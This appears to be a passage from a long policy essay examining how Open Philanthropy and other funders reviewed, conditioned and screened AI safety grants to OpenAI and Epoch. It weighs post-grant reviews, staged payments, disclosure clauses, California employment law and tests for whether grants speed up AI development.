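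Complaint bodies also depend on people who can show what happened to them. If acceleration does harm, it may harm everyone alive slightly, years after the grant, and no one could prove their own share. But some disputes involve particular people, such as the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI was paying. They had a specific grievance against a grantee, and an independent office could have investigated it within weeks.

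Review before funding carries over to AI grants better than measuring harm afterwards, because it doesn't need a comparison group. But virologists can start from a list of seven outcomes, and NIH could compare a hybrid virus with its parent strain. AI funders have no agreed list of this kind, and no law requires them to write one. Their position is much like that of a privately funded virus laboratory, for which the government's safeguards are voluntary.

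## What the funder has published about these grants

On its 2017 page for the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would review the partnership informally each year, and in more depth at the end of the three-year grant to help it decide whether to renew. It doesn't appear to have published the results of any of these reviews. In November 2025, more than five years after the grant ended, the page still described only the planned reviews.

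Open Philanthropy hadn't explicitly promised to publish the results, but readers in 2017 had good reason to expect it to. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, recalled that the organisation at first tended to assume that sharing its findings openly would mean "conducting and publishing in-depth reviews" of every grant. Open Philanthropy also published a review of a different AI grant within weeks of the OpenAI grant.

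### The questions from 2017

Open Philanthropy listed three questions for its follow-up and a test for deciding whether to renew the grant. Outsiders can now answer only some of this themselves.

| What Open Philanthropy planned to ask | What outsiders know |
| --- | --- |
| Has the partnership changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's thinking? | Karnofsky and Moskovitz have made general remarks, but neither has named a decision that changed |
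| Is OpenAI still a leading AI research group? | Yes |
| Do OpenAI's leaders and Open Philanthropy agree about the main risks? | Some safety-minded staff left because they doubted OpenAI's approach, but Open Philanthropy's view at the time isn't public |
| Is OpenAI reducing the risks from AI, or moving that way because of the partnership? | People disagree |

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have renewed the grant, but this is weak evidence of what it thought of the results. By 2020 OpenAI had $1 billion from Microsoft and didn't need another $10 million a year, so perhaps nobody wanted a renewal and the deeper review never happened. Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year afterwards, which suggests he still saw some value in being there.

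### The Future of Life Institute grant

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a competition for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 towards the winning projects. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is a good example of what it could have published about OpenAI.

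Open Philanthropy's staff tried to work out what difference its money had made. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed. Judging by the first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The staff acknowledged that some of the eight might have been funded anyway, through cuts to other projects. The institute reported that the competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy thought its funding had probably added little to such benefits, since the competition would have gone ahead without it.

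The staff also assessed their own part in the competition. Dario Amodei, who sat on the selection panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser, had argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won grants. Howie Lempel, the main contact for the grant, thought the results were worth the money but was less confident that they were worth the substantial time he had spent.

This review relied on the impressions of two people who had worked on the competition, and the institute's staff saw the text before publication, so it wasn't independent. The two people didn't ask whether any of the research had advanced capabilities, though one of their lessons was related. They had grown more worried about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway, in which case safety money pays for ordinary AI research.

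The OpenAI grant was 25 times as large, so the case for reviewing it was stronger. But it would also have been harder to review, because the funder would have had to measure one director's influence rather than read 37 progress reports.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped reviewing every grant

In March 2018, a year into the OpenAI grant, Davis announced that Open Philanthropy would do and publish less follow-up on individual grants than it had planned. Instead, a staff member would usually phone each grantee about every six months and report internally on what had happened. Before renewing a grant, the investigator would revisit the original investigation's questions and score its predictions. Open Philanthropy would prioritize publishing only what was especially informative, such as unusually clear or large lessons.

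The main reason was hits-based giving. Davis argued that if a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, that isn't necessarily a reason to think differently about the world. Most grants for building a field or changing policy also neither clearly succeed nor clearly fail. This reasoning makes sense when a failed grant achieves nothing, but not when it does harm.

Suppose a funder thinks the share of its grants that do serious harm is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If it checks one grant and finds no serious harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 48%. If it finds serious harm, the probability rises to 91%. A funder can therefore learn a lot about its methods from one seriously harmful grant, even when it would learn almost nothing from one ordinary failure.

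Davis's definition of impact also left little room for harm. It first covered grants that had made the world "better (or worse)", but then limited the label to major milestones that staff were reasonably confident had done good. The examples included a success, in which American companies made pledges that would take about 225 million hens out of battery cages, and a disappointment, in which a scheme found seasonal work for 58 Haitian farmers instead of 150. None of them was a grant that had done damage. Davis did warn that much or all of the success with the hens might have been inevitable after the first pledges. So Open Philanthropy was willing to discuss publicly what would have happened anyway when this reduced the credit for a good result.

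### What it has written since

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account by Berger and Oehlsen of the funder's early AI safety work, omits the OpenAI grant, which was by far the largest of the early grants. It describes Open Philanthropy as having focused on academic research, institutions to study policy, and training. It does quote their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who asked in 2020 whether "broadly accelerating AI development" would make a good outcome more likely or leave too little time to prepare. At least one senior person at Open Philanthropy was therefore considering the right question in the year the deeper review of the OpenAI grant was due.

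Open Philanthropy also kept a list of notable lessons. In September 2025, none of the entries was about the OpenAI grant, and most were about how to choose causes and make grants. In one entry, Open Philanthropy introduced a post on the difficulty of being open and explained that its staff no longer found it "mysterious" that so few major foundations are open.

Open Philanthropy has written much more about Epoch, all of it favourable. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its post for potential donors, lists Epoch's data among the successes of AI safety philanthropy. The post came out six months after the founders announced Mechanize. Open Philanthropy discussed only one mistake of its own, which was being slow to fund technical safety work.

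In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $68 million renewal for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. The $22.7 million grant of October is a third of that, so it is probably the first instalment. Coefficient Giving named the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal, but gave its reasons in a single sentence. Neither post mentions Mechanize, although a renewal this large was an obvious occasion to explain why the episode hadn't changed the funder's mind. Coefficient Giving still explains some very large commitments at length, as Reid did in November for global health.

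Berger's letter of March 2026 is the organisation's fullest recent account of its results. He listed its biggest successes: saving over 100,000 lives through global health grants, supporting late trials of a malaria vaccine, backing the campaign to build more housing, helping to start the field of AI safety, and improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. He admitted that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. But he didn't discuss the OpenAI grant, or whether any other grant had sped up AI.

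Berger argued in the letter that early work brings compounding benefits, especially in AI safety, because hardly anyone was funding it a decade ago. Early harm could compound for the same reason. OpenAI was also small in 2017, and the $30 million grant was more than a fifth of its early donations. If $250,000 for a student project could matter as much as he believes, the OpenAI grant could have mattered a lot too. Berger could reply that OpenAI had rich donors and strong competitors, so its growth depended less on any one grant. That would be a good answer, but he would also have to consider how much the successes on his list depended on any one grant.

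The people involved in the grants have said more about them than the organisation has. Karnofsky gave his verdict in an interview, and Moskovitz described what he had found in old messages. Tuna told Forbes India that she and her husband, Moskovitz, had backed AI laboratories "before it was obvious" they would make money. According to the magazine, neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, so they have no direct financial reason to protect its reputation.

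### Reasons for saying little

Directors normally have to keep board discussions confidential, even after they leave, which may be why nobody has named a decision that Karnofsky changed. But this doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy hasn't described its own thinking. It doesn't need OpenAI's permission to say whether it considered acceleration in 2017 or what it would do differently. Former directors have also testified about some of the board's later conflicts in Musk's lawsuit, so those are no longer secret.

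A frank review can also hurt a grantee. One participant in a forum discussion imagined Open Philanthropy announcing that a small group it had funded was terrible because its chief executive was incompetent. Few funders would publish that, and applicants would be wary of one that did. The staff left most projects unnamed in the Future of Life Institute review for this reason. The risk of harm is a strong reason to protect a charity with five employees but a weak reason to protect OpenAI. Epoch falls between the two because a critical review could hurt the staff who stayed.

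The same participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy mostly made grants and didn't recommend charities to the public. GiveWell, which does, keeps a public page of its own mistakes and expects the groups it funds to accept open discussion of bad results as well as good ones. But this difference is shrinking, because in 2025 the funder directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Berger's letter. These donors have as much reason as GiveWell's to want a list of grants that did harm. GiveWell's page wouldn't be a perfect model, though, because it tries to include preventable mistakes, and a sensible grant that did great harm might not qualify.

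Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on what it can achieve. It expects a new grantmaker to make $30 million of grants a year, so if one spent three months on a review, about $7.5 million of grants might go unmade. That is less than 1% of what it expects to commit to AI safety this year. The review would be worth the time if it made the rest of the money even 1% more effective. An outside researcher could do much of the work.

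A cheaper method is to have grantees report on their own work. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* prints reports from grantees of a small grant programme, alongside comments from the person who runs it. But many grantees hadn't replied, and a grantee is unlikely to volunteer that its work did harm.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had no "institutional view" on AI because its staff often disagreed. A review could include those disagreements, but staff may prefer to write nothing because they fear the kind of punishment Fowler demanded.

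Yet Berger has publicly admitted a mistake over another grant, which helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that effective altruists bought for conferences. He wrote that he should have objected when he was co-chief executive. One reader called the report one of the most honest things Open Philanthropy had published. That grant mainly damaged reputations, which is easier to see and apologise for than faster AI development.

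### What a useful review would contain

Open Philanthropy's records from 2017 would be the most valuable material. Its staff often record predictions about grants and score them later. If they did so for the OpenAI grant, publishing the original predictions would show what they expected at the time, without the influence of hindsight. The review should also include the names of the advisers who took part and whether anyone raised the danger of speeding up AI.

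Other records could improve the estimate of how much the grants sped up AI development. Open Philanthropy knows when it paid each instalment, so it could confirm whether the $20 million OpenAI received in 2018 came from Open Philanthropy. It could also publish the messages Moskovitz consulted, to the extent that the other people in them agreed. These might show who else was ready to fund OpenAI.

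Assessing the board seat would require a different method. With OpenAI's consent, someone with no ties to OpenAI or the funder could read the board minutes, interview former directors, and publish only a judgement of how many important decisions Karnofsky had changed. Readers would have to trust that person instead of relying on Karnofsky and Moskovitz, as they do now.

A review of the Epoch grants could be short. The funder could say when it learned of Mechanize, whether it had already decided by then on the $8.5 million grant of April 2025, and what it asked Epoch's leaders before recommending $68 million more.

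A funder's record will look too bad if it reviews only the grants that critics complain about, and too good if it reviews only its favourites. It could avoid both problems by reviewing every grant above a fixed size, such as $20 million. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants of that size for AI and other catastrophic risks in 2026, so after a three-year wait like the one planned for OpenAI, the reviews would begin in 2029. But Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so it would do better to publish a rougher review after one year, while it can still use the lessons.

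## Vetting grantees and attaching conditions

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for safety research money in 2017 and got general support instead. A funder sets terms, such as what a grant can be spent on, before it pays, when it has the most leverage. Different terms would have changed parts of the OpenAI and Epoch cases, but probably no terms would have prevented the founding of Mechanize.

### Restricting what the money buys

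A project grant pays for specified work, and the recipient has to account for how it spends the money. But the grant can free up money the recipient would have spent on that work anyway. Suppose OpenAI had planned to spend $3 million a year on safety research, and Open Philanthropy had given it $10 million a year for safety alone. OpenAI could have moved its $3 million to capabilities work, so the grant would have added only $7 million of safety work. If acceleration depends on the amount freed up, the central estimate of acceleration falls from a week to about two days.

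A restriction that tight might have been unworkable. OpenAI spent about $29 million in 2017 and might not have found enough safety researchers to use $10 million a year. A smaller grant might not have come with a board seat. The restriction would also have allowed training on human feedback, which was safety research and later helped make ChatGPT popular.

A project grant to Epoch would have bought much the same data and forecasts. The funder could have required staff to record their hours, which would have shown whether safety money paid for any of the preparation for Mechanize.

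### Paying in stages

Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI three yearly instalments, but the published terms did not require OpenAI to meet any condition before receiving the second or third. A condition about OpenAI's structure might have let Open Philanthropy withhold the last $10 million when OpenAI registered its for-profit company in September 2018. Losing that money would have hurt OpenAI, which ended the year with $18.9 million in cash. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and after that OpenAI could have ignored a threat to withhold the grant.

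Paying in stages gives a funder far more power over Epoch, which got about 90% of its early donations from Open Philanthropy. If October's $22.7 million was the first instalment of the $68 million renewal, about $45 million is still to come. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker describes making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones as one of the ordinary ways to reshape a proposal.

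The stages can be very short. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) offers planning grants of three or six months to people with new ideas for aligning superintelligence, so they can develop a full proposal. This lets the funder learn more at low cost before committing millions. But an established group would struggle to hire good people with only six months of funding, and its staff might avoid annoying the funder as each renewal approached.

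### Publication, contracts and ownership

Companies that sponsor university research often get a month or two to check a paper for patentable inventions before it comes out. A safety funder could use a similar delay to ask an outside expert whether a paper would help AI developers more than safety researchers. Such a review would have done little about training from human feedback, because OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together and could use it whether or not they published it. Epoch was already dropping projects or cutting details it thought might do harm.

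Letting a funder block publication would be worse than having no review. If Epoch's largest funder could suppress a forecast that AI was less dangerous than expected, readers would have little reason to trust Epoch's more alarming forecasts. A fixed delay before publication, with the grantee making the final decision, avoids most of this problem.

A disclosure requirement would have helped Epoch more. Open Philanthropy could have required Epoch to tell it about any contract with an AI company before signing, and to tell everyone who contributed to the work. Epoch would then have had to get OpenAI to accept these terms or turn down the FrontierMath contract. The mathematicians would have known who was paying before they wrote their problems. OpenAI might have gone elsewhere, but the requirement would have been almost no burden on Open Philanthropy.

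A funder that doesn't want an AI company to own a benchmark, as OpenAI owned its FrontierMath problems, can pay for the benchmark itself. It can also require grantees to hide some answers from every company, as Epoch planned to do with the answers to 50 problems. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A test of that size would expose gross cheating, but not a small advantage from having seen the other problems.

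These terms also matter for newer grants. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* invited proposals for harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, on the grounds that many plans for governing AI rely on knowing what it can do.

### Refunds, key people and board seats

A refund clause has to define which money is unspent, since general support is mixed with the grantee's other funds. Under the simplest rule, the funder gets back a share of the remaining cash equal to its share of donations. Open Philanthropy supplied a little over a fifth of OpenAI's early donations, and OpenAI had $18.9 million in cash at the end of 2018, so the refund would have been about $4 million. The threat of losing that amount is very unlikely to have made OpenAI give up its for-profit plans.

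A key-person clause would have suited Epoch better. It lets a funder pause payments if named people leave, until the two sides have discussed what happens next. American research agencies similarly require a university to get approval before replacing the scientist who leads a grant. Open Philanthropy could have named Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, and reviewed the $8.5 million grant when he left. The clause wouldn't have stopped him from leaving or recovered wages he had already earned.

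A board seat gives a funder information and a vote, but a director has to act in the organisation's interests, not the funder's. Open Philanthropy therefore couldn't have bought Karnofsky's vote on a particular question. It could have negotiated a longer-lasting right to information, such as a yearly report for ten years on how many researchers worked on alignment and which releases the board had discussed. The reports could have continued after the directors Open Philanthropy trusted lost their seats in 2023, and they would have helped anyone assessing what the grant achieved.

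### What the law allows

California voids most contracts that stop people from working in a lawful profession or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for limited restrictions on employees. Even a requirement that staff wait one year before founding a company like Mechanize, which is in San Francisco, would therefore be unenforceable against most staff in California. Since 2024, state law has applied this rule to contracts signed outside the state.

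The ban also covers financial penalties for taking a competing job. In 1965 the same court struck down a clause that ended a retired employee's pension if he worked for a competitor. A funder that promised Epoch's staff a bonus for staying out of AI companies would probably face the same objection.

Employers can still forbid staff to build a competing business on paid time, and can protect trade secrets. California limits their claims on inventions that employees make on their own time with their own equipment, but generally not if the invention relates to the employer's business. Employers do not own their employees' general skills. A promise by the grantee itself, such as not selling training data to AI companies during the grant, is easier to defend, because California courts judge restrictions between businesses by whether they are reasonable.

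When a private foundation gives to a company, American tax law normally requires a written agreement on the charitable purpose, regular reports, and a promise to repay money spent on anything else. OpenAI was a public charity in 2017, so the law didn't require these terms for grants to it. Donors to a charity can negotiate terms of their own, but without such an agreement, it is usually up to state attorneys general, not donors, to sue if the charity strays from its mission.

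Legal work also influences what gets funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small early grants, closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF*, a post by one of its managers, explains that many of the grants the managers found most exciting, such as those to individuals, companies and work close to policy, also created the most legal risk. The manager had begun to choose grants partly based on what the host charity could handle. Adding conditions to these legally risky grants would mean even more legal work.

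### What funders ask now

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to continue working, has the most explicit test for acceleration. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm. It is particularly concerned about "work that may contribute to significantly faster AI progress", and also about work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

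One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others can add their own scores. The average has to exceed a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Negative scores let a manager record expected harm, which was not possible in Karnofsky's original example of hits-based giving. But if four managers score a grant +5 and a fifth scores it −5, the average is 3, which passes if the threshold is below 3. Averaging helps prevent one overcautious manager from blocking a grant, but it can also override the only manager who has noticed a danger.

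Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced a much larger call for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. It offered project grants and general support, and required legal checks before payment. New organisations needed more investigation than other applicants. The call set no general test for whether a project might speed up AI development.

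Some of Open Philanthropy's rules for individual research areas help keep safety money out of routine product improvement. For research on how models break their developers' rules, it wanted studies of cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, rather than ordinary mistakes, which it expected developers to fix as their models improved.

Another area aims to make models reason in readable text instead of inside the network, where people can't easily follow it. Applicants had to go beyond what companies already had reason to do and widen the gap between a model's performance with and without written reasoning. Researchers can meet the gap requirement by making the model perform either worse without written reasoning or better with it, though the second could give developers a more capable model.

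Open Philanthropy's call for AI policy work had a broader criterion, "project risks", which a summary of *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists alongside cost-effectiveness and track record. This criterion could cover acceleration, but an applicant wouldn't know whether it did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, uses a system called the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost. *Closing the LTFF* reports that the system has distributed over $100 million, and that a new programme, Lightcone Commons, will use it to give away $15–25 million in its first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the donors.

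A donor who fears acceleration can choose evaluators who take that risk seriously. But another donor may choose evaluators who don't and fund the same project alone, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Lightcone Commons can also fund companies, and misjudging their effect on acceleration might matter more.

The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, puts more emphasis on speed. EA Funds, which runs it, describes it as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to achieve little or nothing. The launch announcement includes no test for capabilities work. The fund does plan to publish quarterly reports that assess the impact of its grants, and these could record harm as well as success. Grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so a long contract for each one would be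 excessive.

### The pressure to move quickly

The 2025 call helped Open Philanthropy raise its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. According to the letter from Coefficient Giving's chief executive, the 2025 money funded more than 200 grants, so the average was under $800,000. The team changed its approval process for the call to move faster, and other teams were considering similar changes.

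Applicants began with a 300-word statement, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. For a small grant, a full proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

Grantmakers have good reasons to hurry. One former grantmaker roughly estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time workers investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. The same person saw promising applications rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. If AI is advancing quickly, a safety project that starts six months late may be worth much less.

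But a basic check for acceleration needn't take long. Two hours on each of 200 grants would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. At $30 million of grants a year per grantmaker, losing those ten weeks would delay or prevent about $6 million of grants, under 4% of the year's total. The check would be worthwhile if it prevented one grant that would have done more than $6 million worth of harm.

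Many of those checks could be even shorter. A grantmaker could spend a few minutes approving a study of how models deceive their supervisors, and a day reviewing a new training method or a benchmark that an AI company wants to buy. A slower process makes the most sense for the few largest grants.

### Must grantees agree with the funder?

After the Mechanize announcement, someone suggested that safety groups should hire people who share their values. Another person replied that most people had misunderstood Epoch's values, and that funders should examine the whole organisation as well as its proposal. These responses lead to different kinds of screening, because a funder can find out what a group believes without making agreement a condition of the grant.

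Requiring grantees to believe that AI is dangerous would be especially damaging for forecasting. A sceptic has more reason to trust the Epoch data in warnings such as *AI 2027* because Epoch's director disagreed with those warnings. If everyone at Epoch had to hold that belief, its forecasts would look like advocacy even when they were right.

Testing applicants' opinions also rewards those who hide them. If ten of 100 applicants favour faster AI and five of them admit it, the funder rejects those five and keeps the five who hid their views. A California grantee that tested its staff might also break the state's law against controlling employees' political activities, if opinions about AI policy count as political.

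Funders can instead specify what a grant is for and leave opinions alone.

| A condition about the work | A condition about opinions |
| --- | --- |
| Publish forecasts whichever way they point | Staff must expect AI to be dangerous |
| Sell no training data to AI companies during the grant | Staff must want AI to arrive later |
| Tell contributors which companies are paying | Staff must disapprove of those companies |

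Someone who hopes powerful AI arrives tomorrow could honestly accept everything in the first column. This is a strong argument against the claim that any screening destroys independence. Still, too many conditions about the work could restrict a group. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

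Grant conditions on Epoch's work wouldn't have stopped Besiroglu and his colleagues from founding Mechanize after they left Epoch. Contracts also can't anticipate every decision, and grantees will make the remaining ones partly based on what they want. For example, Epoch dropped some projects because they might draw attention to a topic, and its leaders' views of AI risk presumably affected which ones it dropped.

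Questions about aims matter most when a grantee has a lot of discretion and outsiders can't easily check its work. Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI $30 million to spend as it chose, so the funder had a much stronger reason to ask OpenAI's leaders how they would respond to a race than to ask everyone who compiles Epoch's data whether they would like AI to arrive sooner.
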